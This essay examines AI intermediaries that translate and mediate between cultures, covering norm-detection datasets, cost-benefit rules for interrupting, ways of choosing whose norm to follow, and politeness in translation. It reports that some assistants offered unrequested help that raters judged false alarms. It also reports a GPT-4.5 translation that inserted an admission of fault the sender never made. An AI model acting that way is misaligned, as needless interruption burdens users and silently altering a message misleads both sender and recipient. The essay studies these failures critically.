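Even people who know a culture well disagree about what breaks its norms. In *RENOVI*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 9,258 dialogues about Chinese norms to train and test systems such as SADAS. People wrote 512 of them and ChatGPT generated the rest. Inspectors reviewed the labels on all the human-written dialogues and 500 of the generated ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.68 on whether a sentence broke a norm and 0.59 on whether the impact was high. They could not agree on the labels for 28% of the dialogues, so a chief annotator settled those, which means that a system that scores well on this data has partly learned one person's judgment.

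Real conversations are harder to judge. For *MINDS* (Sahu, Som and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people held 31 conversations in which one person spoke English and the other Mandarin or Spanish. In one example, raters accepted "I want the junior surgeon who performed the operation to be fired" as a request but marked it as a violation of the norm for criticism, so a single verdict on the sentence would leave out one of these judgments.

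The best system that Sahu and colleagues tested gave GPT-4o the recent conversation and written descriptions of the norms. It correctly judged whether a sentence followed or broke a norm 63.6% of the time. We can't tell from this figure how many violations the system caught, because about 88% of the raters' labels were for following a norm. Newer models would probably score higher, though disagreement between raters limits how high a meaningful score can be.

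A detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are right, also depends on how common violations are. In RENOVI's human-written dialogues, 1,076 of 7,830 utterances are violations, about 14%. If SADAS's detector achieved its precision of 0.812 on dialogues like these, it must have raised a false alarm on about 2.5% of the acceptable utterances. In the Mandarin conversations in *MINDS*, only about 5% of the labels are violations. With the same error rates, the detector's precision there would fall to about 0.60, because there would be fewer violations to detect and more acceptable utterances to misjudge.

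General-purpose assistants have had a similar problem. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested when models offer unrequested help with coding, writing and daily tasks. A panel of AI judges, which agreed with human volunteers in 89% of cases, rated more than half of the offers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as false alarms. The figure was 23% for a smaller model that they trained to weigh the downsides of speaking and staying silent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old now, and the tasks involved one user, not two, but the bias towards speaking up is worth checking for in any new system. Language models have also timed their interventions poorly in simulated disputes.

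### Whether an interruption is worth its cost

How sure a system must be before it interrupts depends on what is at stake. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out a rule for LookOut, an email assistant at Microsoft that guessed when a user wanted to schedule a meeting. The user either wants help or does not, and the assistant either acts or does nothing, which gives four possible outcomes. The values the designer assigns to these outcomes determine how likely it must be that the user wants help before acting is better on average than doing nothing. At intermediate probabilities, LookOut could ask the user, and Horvitz counted the annoyance of a needless question against asking.

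The same reasoning applies to an intermediary. It should interrupt when

p × B > (1 − p) × C + T

Here p is the probability that there is a real conflict, or a misunderstanding that matters. B is the harm that interrupting would avoid, C is the cost of interrupting when nothing is wrong, and T is the cost of the delay, which the parties pay either way. Rearranging gives the lowest probability that justifies an interruption:

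p* = (C + T) / (B + C)

Suppose the intermediary estimates a 30% chance of trouble in each of two conversations. In one, a casual chat, a colleague has turned down another's lunch invitation a little bluntly. In the other, a patient being asked to consent to an operation has nodded throughout the explanation. The values in the table are invented, and one point represents a mildly awkward moment.

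| | Casual chat | Consent talk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a real problem (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Harm avoided (B) | 2 | 100 |
| Cost if the interruption is needless (C) | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of delay (T) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected benefit, p × B | 0.6 | 30 |
| Expected cost, (1 − p) × C + T | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Lowest probability that justifies interrupting (p*) | 50% | 3.9% |
| **Decision** | **Stay silent** | **Interrupt** |

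A needless interruption does more harm in the consent talk than in the chat, because the doctor may resent it and the patient may feel that someone doubts his intelligence. But this harm is small compared with that of an operation the patient did not understand or want. Interrupting remains the better choice unless the harm avoided falls from 100 to about 10. In the chat, the harm avoided would have to double from 2 to 4 before interrupting became worthwhile, which could happen if the invitation came from the department head.

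B counts only the harm that the interruption would actually prevent. An unexplained warning, like those CIRANO's users complained about, takes as long to read as a good one but prevents less harm. A question has no value if its answer would not change anything, however uncertain the system is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this idea into an assistant that asks a question only if the expected improvement in its final decision outweighs the burden on the user. In one test, a correct guess of an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. Across this and other tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that a similar method completed more tasks successfully while asking fewer questions. Both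 methods dealt with a single user who wanted something done, so neither had to account for how a question to one person looks to another.

There is also the chance that people will ignore the help. Fu and colleagues therefore estimate two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept it. Their system speaks only if the chance of acceptance is at least

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

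where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of missing a real need, and p_need the probability that the need is real. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm and the need is certain, a 20% chance of acceptance is enough. If the need is only 25% likely, the required chance rises to 50%.

The weak point in all these rules is the probability estimates. When Fu and colleagues used the threshold without the rest of their system, a fixed cut-off of 50% worked better than one that varied with the estimated need, because the estimates were unreliable. An operator can check the estimates by taking the cases in which the intermediary reported a 30% chance of trouble and seeing whether trouble occurred in about 30% of them. Until somebody has done this for the languages and settings concerned, a few plain instructions, such as "always check understanding before a patient signs",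 are probably safer than a calculation.

Such an instruction also addresses a problem with judging each sentence separately. Suppose the consent talk raises five independent doubts, each with a 3% chance of being serious. None reaches the 3.9% threshold, so the system would let all five pass. Yet the chance that at least one is serious is about 14%, which easily justifies an interruption. Asking the patient once to describe the operation in his own words can cover all five doubts, and it annoys him and the doctor less than five separate questions would.

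*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected the results of a task. NCIHC's draft recommends interrupting at natural pauses in the conversation. An intermediary can usually wait until the end of an explanation, but a question is much less useful after the patient has signed.

### Four ways to respond

Interrupting can mean several things, and some are much more disruptive than others.

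| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Little is at stake, or the parties can sort it out themselves | A real problem goes unnoticed |
| Ask one party privately | A speaker may be about to offend by accident | The other party suspects a secret conversation |
| Explain to both | Each side is relying on an assumption that the other does not know about | The explanation is wrong, or relies on a stereotype |
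| Pause the conversation | Someone is about to take a serious step that is hard to undo | Delay, which may itself do harm |

People often repair their own mistakes, so an intermediary is sometimes right to stay silent. In the CIRANO pilot, a student gave his dog as an excuse for missing a party and realised at once that this was a poor reason. He and his teacher laughed, and he tried again, without a warning from the system. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) presents generated dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean in which a speaker breaks a norm and then repairs the damage, for example by apologising or explaining. The dialogues were meant to train models to make such repairs themselves, but they also show the kind of repair an intermediary might cut short by interrupting too early. In a casual chat, the intermediary could wait another turn or two before deciding that the speakers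 need help.

Asking privately works best before the intermediary delivers the message, as when the interpreter let the medical resident rephrase his tactless remark. But the other party may notice. One doctor in the review by Bhalla and colleagues complained of interpreters who talk at length with a patient and then report only that she said yes: "I need to know what I'm missing." Under NCIHC's draft standards on *Effective Communication*, interpreters should keep all parties informed of what anyone says in a side conversation. An intermediary that followed this strictly would have to report the original wording, so it could never spare anyone an accidental insult. A reasonable compromise is to mention these private checks in the opening statement, show when one is under way, and report everything said in any other private exchange.

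Explaining the conflict to both parties is better when neither has done anything wrong. NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters* (2005) gives the example of a doctor who asks a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to take a medicine by mouth. The interpreter may point out the possible conflict. If the fast ends at sunset and the medicine can wait until then, an evening dose would satisfy both, but they can only find this out if somebody mentions the fast. The system should phrase its explanation as a question, such as "Would taking this during the day be a problem for you?", because even accurate knowledge of the patient's religion may not apply to him.

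The man who nods needs a pause before he signs. The system could tell him and the doctor that it cannot judge from his short answers whether the translation was clear, and suggest that he describe the operation in his own words. This explanation is true, and it blames the translation rather than him. It also avoids claiming that people from his country defer to doctors, which would embarrass him and might be false. If his answer is still unclear, the system should ask for a qualified human interpreter, unless waiting would be more dangerous than going ahead.

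Some of these interruptions are avoidable. Bhalla and colleagues describe a medical team that introduced a short meeting before each appointment. The doctor told the interpreter about the patient's condition and the aim of the treatment, and asked what might cause difficulty in the patient's language or culture. An AI intermediary could ask the doctor for the same information beforehand. It could then suggest that she plan to ask the patient for his own account of the operation, so that the check is part of the appointment and nobody has to interrupt.

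## Deciding whose norm to follow

An intermediary that has noticed a conflict still has a message to deliver, and whatever it does will suit one norm better than another. Much can depend on the choice, as with the American employee's email to her Japanese department head ("I need two more days. Please confirm.") and the son who wants the hospital's translation system to keep a cancer diagnosis from his mother. In a third case, the supplier and the buyer have not yet signed anything when he asks the intermediary to arrange delivery of a $300 watch to her. To him, a gift opens the relationship, and returning it would be an insult. Her employer forbids staff to accept anything worth more than $50 from a company that wants a contract.

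### Five rules and where they fail

The recipient's norm is the natural choice for a translator. The reader judges a message by her own norms, the message succeeds only if she takes it as the writer meant it, and the writer usually cares more about the effect than the exact wording. If all of that is true, the department head should get an apology and honorifics. But sometimes the writer means to be blunt. If the employee writes "Do not call me at home again" to a manager who expects his staff to hedge, softening the message to meet his expectations would remove its point.

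The system also has to know the recipient's norm. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) retell the philosopher Peter Railton's example of a traveller stuck overnight in Tokyo, where an old university friend lives. She would like to see him but can't tell whether an unexpected call would be impolite, or whether he would feel slighted if she didn't call.

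One reason to follow the sender's norm is that the employee will have to answer for her words, so she should decide how they sound. Another is that a reader who knows the message comes from abroad can make allowances. The second reason is weaker, because people make allowances when they notice that the writer is foreign. They forgive a missing apology in a learner's halting Japanese, but in a fluent machine translation the same omission looks like a deliberate slight.

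A hospital or company that deploys the system may prefer that it follow the norm of the place. It can argue that people need to know in advance which norm applies, that an institution can announce one to everybody who comes in, and that whoever stays has accepted it. Leibo and colleagues' theory supports this reasoning up to a point. They define a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval, and they argue that what is appropriate depends on the situation, people's roles and the culture. Even if one model runs both apps, the same joke can therefore be wrong in a technical support app and fine in a comedy-writing app, where users have little reason to complain about jokes because they chose to open it.

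A patient may not choose her hospital, because an ambulance may take her there. A video call between two offices has no single location whose customs could apply, and when the parties do share a location, the stronger one often owns it. Local custom can also be unfair. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which women volunteered for unrewarding tasks more often than men, and colleagues also asked them more often. A scheduling assistant that copied this custom would keep assigning women to take the minutes. The theory explains how people come to regard such a custom as appropriate, but its proponents state that appropriate behaviour need not be morally good.

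Alternatively, the parties could accept a norm for this occasion only. The argument for this is that neither culture has authority over the other, people can bind themselves by consent, and they can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The last premise resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea of overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies can each support the same political principles for their own reasons. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but the philosopher David Wong (2025) argues in *Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism* that the idea has significant limitations when people face concrete conflicts. Wong would replace a single universal ideal with a toolkit of values that people weigh as circumstances require.

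Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, turned a version of Rawls's idea into a procedure for language models. They trained eight models, each on survey answers from a different country, and had pairs negotiate over contentious questions. Each model scored higher for positions close to both sides' starting principles, with a bonus for new proposals, and the negotiation ended when neither could improve its score. In ordinary debates between the American and Thai models, the compromises had drifted towards the values of English-speaking countries, but the new procedure gave more balanced results.

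Even so, the models' final positions matched their original ones on only 56% of ten basic values, compared with 50% after ordinary debate. An intermediary that negotiated a norm on people's behalf could give up things they care about. The procedure also resembles bargaining more than it does Rawls's idea that each side should support the shared principles on moral grounds, not because they were the best terms available.

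Consent means little when someone cannot refuse. A supplier who will go bankrupt without the order may accept any norm the buyer suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* raises the same problem for whole societies: it may be prudent for people with little power to accept a bargain, but that does not obviously give its terms moral authority.

Finally, the system could state the conflict and let the parties decide. They know their own lives better than it does, they will live with the result, and they cannot object to a choice that the system makes silently. In 1984, Wong defended the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them, assuming they were rational and well informed. This principle also supports letting the parties decide, because if two conflicting moralities can both be true, a system that imposes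 one side's norm may have no justification that the other side could accept. However, Wong derived the principle from Immanuel Kant, who rejected relativism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a relativist still has reason to hold it.

In the hospital, the system can't state the conflict without influencing how it is resolved. If it tells the woman that her son and her doctor disagree about whether she should hear her diagnosis, she has already learned most of it. If it tells only the two men, they will decide for her.

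| Rule | Blunt email | Request for silence | Gift before a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's norm | The system adds an apology and honorifics, which probably works | Nobody knows the patient's norm until somebody asks her | The buyer returns the watch and the supplier feels insulted |
| Sender's norm | The email stays blunt and the department head may take offence | The doctor tells the patient outright, perhaps against her wishes | The watch arrives and the buyer breaks her employer's rule |
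| Norm of the place | It depends on which office's style counts | The hospital's rules apply, whatever the family thinks of them | The employer's rule applies and somebody has to explain it tactfully |
| Norm both accept for the occasion | The system changes the tone but keeps the two days and the request to confirm | It works only if the patient takes part in the agreement | The supplier brings something small for the whole office |
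| State the conflict and let the parties decide | It works, but takes too long for a two-line email | The explanation gives the secret away | It works, as long as they stay within the employer's rule |

No rule in the table works for every case. The email is the easiest case because only its wording is at stake, so the recipient's norm is a good default unless the sender objects. For the watch, the employer's rule must take precedence because the supplier and the buyer cannot waive it between themselves. The hospital is the hardest case because the two men disagree about what to tell a third person about her own diagnosis. She should count as a party because the diagnosis is hers, but the rules that rely on the parties' agreement give different answers depending on whether she does.

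### Looking for an act that both norms permit

Often the system can avoid choosing between the norms. Wong, in *Making An Effort To Understand*, gives a moral reason to try. He describes morality as a cultural invention that helps people cooperate and order their own conflicting motives. Because cooperation can take different forms, he thinks there is more than one true morality, though norms that prevented cooperation would not qualify. Serious disagreement is therefore inevitable, and he concludes that any adequate morality must include a value he calls accommodation. Sullivan (2016), in *Moral Relativism and Chinese Philosophy*, quotes Wong's definition of accommodation as supporting "noncoercive and constructive relations with others" whose ethical beliefs conflict with one's own. It includes learning from them and being willing to compromise.

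Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They doubt that rational people would agree on a single ethics even with unlimited time and information, and treat lasting disagreement as normal. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Opposing politicians can pass a law together without sharing values, and on this view the son and the doctor need only find a next step that both can accept.

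Many moral objectivists, who think that moral questions have right answers for everyone, hold that one side in a moral disagreement has usually got a fact or an inference wrong, so they would look for that mistake first. If the son believes that hearing the word "cancer" will kill his mother sooner, the doctor should discuss that belief with him before anyone negotiates. Leibo and colleagues can accept this advice, because they too distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

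An intermediary can search for a shared act in four steps:

1. Ask each party what their norm rules out and what it is meant to protect.
2. Vary the act by changing its wording, its timing, who speaks, who is present or who receives it.
3. Discard every version that either norm forbids.
4. Check whether the remaining versions would harm anyone else.

In the watch example, the supplier might explain that a gift shows he is serious, and the buyer might explain that her employer's rule stops suppliers from buying favours from individual employees. A $30 box of tea for the whole office could satisfy both. A gift after the signing could too, if the employer's rule allows it by then. The system should suggest these options and let the supplier choose, because he may think a cheap gift is worse than none.

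The search can fail because no act satisfies both norms. Wong cites a study in which all the American respondents thought it wrong to steal a train ticket when that was the only way to reach a best friend's wedding, while most of the Indian respondents thought it a duty. Something similar could happen in the hospital. Asking the woman how much she wants to know looked acceptable to both men, but the son may realise that the question itself suggests bad news, and object to that too.

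Two parties can also share a norm that harms someone else. For example, the supplier may offer the buyer cash, and both may regard this as normal even though it is a bribe at her employer's expense. The fourth step is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if the system has information about who else the act affects.

### Trying reversible acts first

If the system still does not know which norm to follow, it should start with something it can undo. A mistake then does less harm, and the parties may say something in the meantime that settles the matter. The interpreter who asked the medical resident how to convey his tactless remark took this approach. She could still have translated the remark in full after asking, but she could not have taken it back once the patient had heard it.

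Bhalla and colleagues describe another interpreter, who was walking with a patient between appointments when the patient said that her husband hit her. The interpreter thought the medical team should know but could not tell them without the patient's permission. The patient eventually agreed and got more help as a result. If the interpreter had told the team at once, she could not have taken the information back, and the patient might have stopped confiding in her.

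The same approach works for the email, which the system can hold as a draft until the employee has seen the softer version. The buyer can hand the watch to her employer, which can record it and store it unopened while someone explains the rule to the supplier. In the hospital, the doctor can ask the woman whether she wants to discuss her results today, and with whom.

This approach fails when waiting causes irreversible harm. If the woman needs treatment this month, a few weeks of tactful silence could take away her chance to choose it. The patient whose husband hit her might have suffered another attack while the interpreter waited for permission.

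Delay also favours whoever wanted nothing to happen. The son gets his way while the question stays open, and if everyone keeps postponing it, that becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should. A temporary step therefore needs a deadline. For example, the hospital's system could list the conversation about the diagnosis as unfinished and alert the doctor before the next treatment decision.

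### Where accommodation has to stop

Bhalla and colleagues quote an interview about an interpreter who twice told a wife to listen to her husband because "a good Hispanic, Christian woman obeys her husband". The interpreter took the husband's side in the name of a shared culture, though the wife may not have accepted this norm. A clinician who did not speak her language would not have known that the interpreter was telling her what to do. Bhalla and colleagues warn that interpreters who share a patient's background may press the patient to follow their own understanding of a norm. They also cite an author who finds it hard to tell where culture ends and personal opinion begins.

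An AI system could do the same thing less visibly. Suppose the wife says "I don't want this operation," and the system's brief describes women from her country as deferring to their husbands. If the system translates her words as "I would like to discuss this with my husband," the doctor will wait for the husband's answer and never learn that she refused. The system should translate her refusal as she stated it and attribute the husband's opinion to him.

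The clearest reason not to accommodate a cultural norm is that doing so would put someone in danger. The system must not soften "Stop taking these tablets today" into a polite suggestion, even if the instruction sounds abrupt to the patient. If someone faces a serious threat, the system should also stop looking for a compromise and bring in a person who can help.

Coercion is another limit, because agreement counts only if both people could have refused. When one person keeps answering questions meant for another, the system should help arrange a private conversation without saying why. It must also protect what it learns there. When the husband of the patient who had disclosed violence later came to the clinic looking for her, the interpreter claimed not to know her. A system can give the same protection without lying if it never tells anyone who its users are.

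Legal rights set a third limit. The son and the doctor cannot agree between themselves to give up the woman's right to a qualified interpreter. But some laws give one family member authority over another, so obeying the law does not always protect the weaker party.

That party therefore needs protection of her own. The system should consider whom a norm would disadvantage, and if it is the person with less power, her own account should count for more than anyone else's description of her culture. The aim is to protect her ability to choose, so if the wife says in private that she wants her husband to decide, the system should convey that as faithfully as it would a refusal. She may still be saying it because of pressure at home, which one private conversation cannot rule out.

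### The objection that these limits are one culture's norms

A critic could say that these limits merely impose another culture. The husband might object that asking his wife alone already assumes that individuals, not families, make decisions. Leibo and colleagues make an argument that strengthens this objection. They borrow the political theorist Michael Walzer's distinction between thick morality, the detailed values of a particular community, and thin morality, abstract principles such as preventing harm. They argue that designers who try to build in only thin principles inevitably bring in assumptions from their own thick morality.

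Wong replies that human nature limits which moralities can be true. People have similar basic needs, and most are at least partly self-interested, so any morality that works must enable them to cooperate and live worthwhile lives. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) calls the result a "bounded plurality" of true moralities and discusses what it implies for hard disputes, such as those over abortion and female genital cutting. On this account, the case for peaceful, noncoercive relations does not depend on one culture's customs.

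Critics do not accept all of Wong's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his case for accommodation rests on the universal part of his theory, not the relativist part, so a thoroughgoing relativist need not accept it. Reviewing Wong's 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christopher Gowans questions the account of human nature behind the argument. Mahayana Buddhists, for example, hold that everyone can overcome self-interest completely. But this disagreement does little to help the husband, since people who had overcome self-interest would have no use for coercion. Wong's argument seems strong enough to support a rule against coercion, but not every detail of a hospital's consent procedure.

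Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism differently. They grant that rules protecting coexistence are human inventions that vary over time, but argue that people can still study which ones prevent destructive conflict and defend them on practical grounds. This approach, which they call pragmatism, works well for the supplier and the buyer, who could each walk away, but less well for the wife, because a woman who obeys in silence causes no visible conflict. They list coercion and inertia among the things that can keep a society stable, so looking at stability alone would not show that she needs protection.

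The best reply is that people within a culture disagree with one another, and it does not require a universal morality. Gowans raises this disagreement as a problem for relativists, asking whether someone who dissents from her group's norms must be mistaken, and which norms apply to a person who belongs to several groups. The wife, likewise, may be Hispanic and Christian and still think her husband is wrong. If the system refuses to press his view on her, it is staying out of a disagreement between two members of the same culture rather than bringing in a foreign norm.

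This reply does not show that the limits are neutral, since a private conversation gives the wife an opportunity that her husband may think she should not have. But a system without limits would not be neutral either, because it would leave the outcome to whoever already had more power in the family.

The operator should therefore keep the limits few, explain them in the opening statement, and give people a way to challenge them. Leibo and colleagues recommend letting communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within broader constraints, and dividing authority among users, developers, companies and regulators. A hospital that follows this advice has to decide who speaks for a community. If it consults only religious leaders and heads of families, it may hear far more from people like the husband than from people like his wife.

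## Translating politeness without changing the message

An employee with a late report wants two more days, but she doesn't want her department head to think she's rude. An AI translator can help by changing how she asks without changing what she asks for or why. To do this, it can split a message into four parts. Facts are what the sender presents as true. Commitments are what the sender promises or accepts responsibility for. The speech act is what the sender does by writing, such as requesting, refusing or apologising. Tone is what makes the same request sound warm, deferential or curt.

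The table applies the split to a similar email from an experiment by Tenzer and colleagues. In the email, an American employee asks a Japanese supervisor for a two-day extension on a report.

| Part | In the email | May the translator change it without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A dashboard is out of date, and its owner expects to update it within 24 hours | No |
| Commitments | The sender will learn the dashboard's update schedule | No |
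| Speech act | A request for two more days, with an apology for any inconvenience | No, but it may change the grammar |
| Tone | First names and a friendly opening | Yes, unless the sender chose the tone on purpose |

A translator may replace "I need two more days" with "Might I have two more days?", or the reverse, because both are requests. But if it drops "Please confirm", the department head may not realise that the employee is waiting for an answer. Adding "if possible" to "by Friday" also changes the message, because it turns a deadline into a preference.

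Apologies are harder to classify. A Japanese writer may open a request with "I am sorry to trouble you", which admits nothing, whereas "I am sorry I forgot" admits a fault. A translator may add a polite formula like the first if the parties have agreed to such additions, but adding an admission always requires the sender's approval. The opening statement for the supplier and the buyer covered only greetings, forms of address and sentence structure, so an operator who wants the system to add polite formulas should include them in that list.

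In doubtful cases, the system can check whether the translation would leave the recipient with a different belief about what happened, what anyone has promised or what the sender wants. If so, the system should ask.

### Honorifics and the information they need

In Vietnamese, as in Japanese, the translator must choose a form that fits the relationship. *SAGE* (2026) gives an example from a conversation about health care. One model translated "you" as *bạn*, a general word for a friend, which can sound dismissive to an elderly person. A model tuned with experts' help chose *bác*, which shows respect for an elder.

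Users can describe the relationship in ordinary language. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, gave models short instructions about the audience and purpose of English texts. Models given a plain description of the situation were 96% as accurate as those given an explicit formality label. Describing the situation also helped more than ordering a particular tone, so "she runs my department and we have never met" may be a better instruction than "be formal". A good brief would cover distance, power and the size of the request, the three terms in Brown and Levinson's formula.

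In tests across more than 50 languages, instructions raised one mid-sized model's score for suiting the audience by about 17 points out of 100. The gains were 20 to 28 points in Arabic and Japanese, which mark social relations heavily, and 13 to 16 in French, Italian and Dutch. An AI judge gave these scores, and its agreement with native speakers varied by language. The native speakers' own ratings show why suitability needs a separate score. One gave a Khmer translation 100 for meaning but 50 for suitability, and commented, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

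Very small models may not be able to handle the extra instructions. The smallest model Merx and colleagues tested answered in the wrong language or failed to translate in 45.5% of its attempts at Javanese, compared with 7% without instructions. An operator who wants to run a translator on a phone should test for this problem first.

### Skopos theory and the charge of infidelity

The German linguist Hans Vermeer proposed in 1978 that a translation's purpose, or *skopos* in Greek, should determine its form, an idea he and Reiß developed in a 1984 book. The client gives the translator a brief that explains who will read the text, where and for what purpose, and the translator chooses a form to suit. The theory has three rules, in order of priority. The translation must serve its purpose, it must make sense to its readers, and it must stay consistent with the original as far as the purpose requires.

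Briefs of this kind also seem to help language models. Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 translate four Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese. Two professional annotators gave translations made from a brief 8.66 out of 10 and those made from a plain request 7.84. But automatic scores, which measured similarity to a single reference translation, were higher for the plain request. An operator who relied on those scores might choose the version that readers like less.

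Critics say skopos theory permits unfaithful translation because it ranks consistency with the original last. This worry is old. Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024), in *Translating Across Cultures*, recount how French translators of the seventeenth century removed vulgar passages from Greek and Latin works and modernised the references. People called these translations *belles infidèles*, beautiful but unfaithful.

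Vermeer replied that imitating the source can itself be the purpose of a translation, according to a student report from the University of Mainz (2018). So the theory permits fidelity, but the critics complain that it doesn't require it. If the employee's only purpose is to get two more days, a touching but false excuse might serve her best. Christiane Nord, another German scholar, later added a duty of loyalty, under which the translator must not deceive the author or the readers about what the translation does.

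Nord's addition suits an intermediary well because skopos theory is built around a client with a purpose, and a shared intermediary has two parties with different purposes. The employee wants more time, while the department head also wants to know why the report is late. The intermediary can reasonably adjust the tone to suit a purpose, but if it changes the facts, the department head won't learn the reason for the delay. Singh and colleagues, who studied creative adaptation of television dialogue, likewise put factual accuracy first for legal and medical texts. An email about who caused a delay is closer to those texts than to television dialogue.

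### Five emails, three prompts and fifty readers

Tenzer and colleagues tested how much a brief improves workplace translation from English into Japanese. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor. They asked for the extension, declined an event outside working hours, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for incorrect data, and thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal. GPT-4.5 translated each email with three prompts:

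- The plain prompt asked only for a translation.
- The audience prompt described the sender as an American subordinate and the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, natural tone.
- The instructional prompt added rules about titles, honorifics, set phrases, indirectness and apologies.

A Japanese research assistant then marked features such as forms of address, directness and softening in all 15 translations. With the plain prompt, the model kept the first names and only added a polite suffix. The audience prompt produced surnames, and the instructional prompt added job titles. Intensifiers, which mostly strengthened apologies and thanks, rose from 6 in the English emails to 7 with the plain prompt and 12 with each of the other two. With the two longer prompts, the translations no longer tried to thank the supervisor in advance for agreeing.

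Directness changed little and in no clear pattern, even though the instructional prompt explained that Japanese business writing is often indirect. Softening devices did not increase steadily either. The study's counts add up to 12 in the English emails, then 9, 5 and 13 in the translations. A model can evidently get the names and titles right while leaving the request about as direct as before.

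Fifty native speakers of Japanese, whom the researchers recruited online, rated every translation on a seven-point scale.

| Average rating out of 7 | Plain | Audience | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts did significantly better than the plain one on appropriateness (p = 0.008 for the audience prompt and 0.002 for the instructional one), but only the instructional prompt did significantly better on willingness to comply (p = 0.011). The instructional prompt did not do significantly better than the audience prompt on either measure. About two thirds of the gain in appropriateness came from telling the model who was writing to whom and asking for a suitable tone.

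These gains are modest, and readers already rated the plain translations well above the middle of the scale. The raters reported what they would do if they were a supervisor, but no actual supervisor with a deadline to protect received the emails. One of the five emails only expressed thanks, so it is unclear what complying with it would mean. GPT-4.5 is also an old model now.

Work on other models suggests that they still need a brief. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of passages from novels in 12 language directions. By default, the models tended to preserve the meaning rather than adapt the text to its readers, and they often failed to apply cultural facts they knew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that models reproduce the outward signs of politeness but do not apply its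 norms reliably across cultures. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) scored translations of difficult film dialogue against checklists. A full brief raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, though its cultural information contributed only about two percentage points.

### An admission that the sender never made

The raters in Tenzer and colleagues' study never saw the English emails, so they could not tell whether a translation had changed the message. The instructional version of the extension email did change it, by adding the phrase 私の確認不足, "my failure to check properly".

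The sender had blamed the outdated dashboard, passed on a colleague's assurance that the update would come within 24 hours, and apologized only for the inconvenience. In the Japanese version, the sender also admits to carelessness. This changes the facts by giving the delay a second cause, and it changes the speech act by turning an apology for inconvenience into an admission of fault. The promise to learn the update schedule is the same in both versions, but in the Japanese one it looks like an attempt to make up for a mistake.

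The prompt probably encouraged this. It contained an explanation that people of lower status show humility and apologise more often, an instruction to use humble phrases "where suitable", and no rule against adding reasons or admissions. The researchers then classified the phrase as self-deprecation, a Japanese way of softening a request, so they counted the words that made the translation less accurate as evidence of cultural adaptation.

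The model's choice has some justification. A Japanese supervisor might treat the phrase as a formality, and the sender's promise to learn the schedule also suggests that an earlier check would have helped. But the supervisor can't tell that the model supplied the phrase. She might mention it in a performance review or ask what the sender failed to check, and the sender would not know what she meant. In an email about a late shipment, the same phrase could affect whether the supplier or the buyer pays for the delay.

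The translator could have been humble without the admission. In English, a better version would read roughly, "I am very sorry to trouble you when you are busy. The dashboard has not yet been updated, so might I ask for two more days?" This strengthens the sender's apology without adding a cause for the delay. An operator can ask for this by adding "Do not add reasons, admissions or promises" to the brief. A shorter brief would not remove the risk, since the research assistant also found a self-deprecating phrase in the translations from each of the other two prompts.

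### Four ways to handle tone

A system can give the sender or the recipient more control over the tone, but each way of doing so has a cost.

| Procedure | What happens with the extension email | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Literal rendering with a note | The supervisor reads a plain request, with a separate note that such requests are ordinary in the sender's office | She has more to read and may still find the request abrupt |
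| Adaptation with back-translation | The system writes a deferential request and shows the sender an English version of it before delivery | The sender spends time checking, and the English hides most of the honorifics |
| A choice of versions | The sender picks a neutral or a very deferential version | The sender has to compare texts in a language they may not read |
| Asking the sender | The system asks, "Was the delay partly your own mistake?" | The message waits for an answer, and people who get too many questions stop reading them |

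A literal translation is best when the exact wording may matter later, as in a formal complaint. Any accompanying note should describe the sender's own habits if possible, not those of Americans in general.

Back-translation would have caught the false admission, since "my failure to check properly" is as conspicuous in English as in Japanese. It is much worse at checking tone. The endings *desu* and *degozaimasu* both translate back as "is", so the sender also needs a short description of the tone, such as "very formal, suitable for a senior manager". A separate model that has not been given the original should produce the back-translation, because the model that wrote the Japanese might repeat the original English, which would hide any changes.

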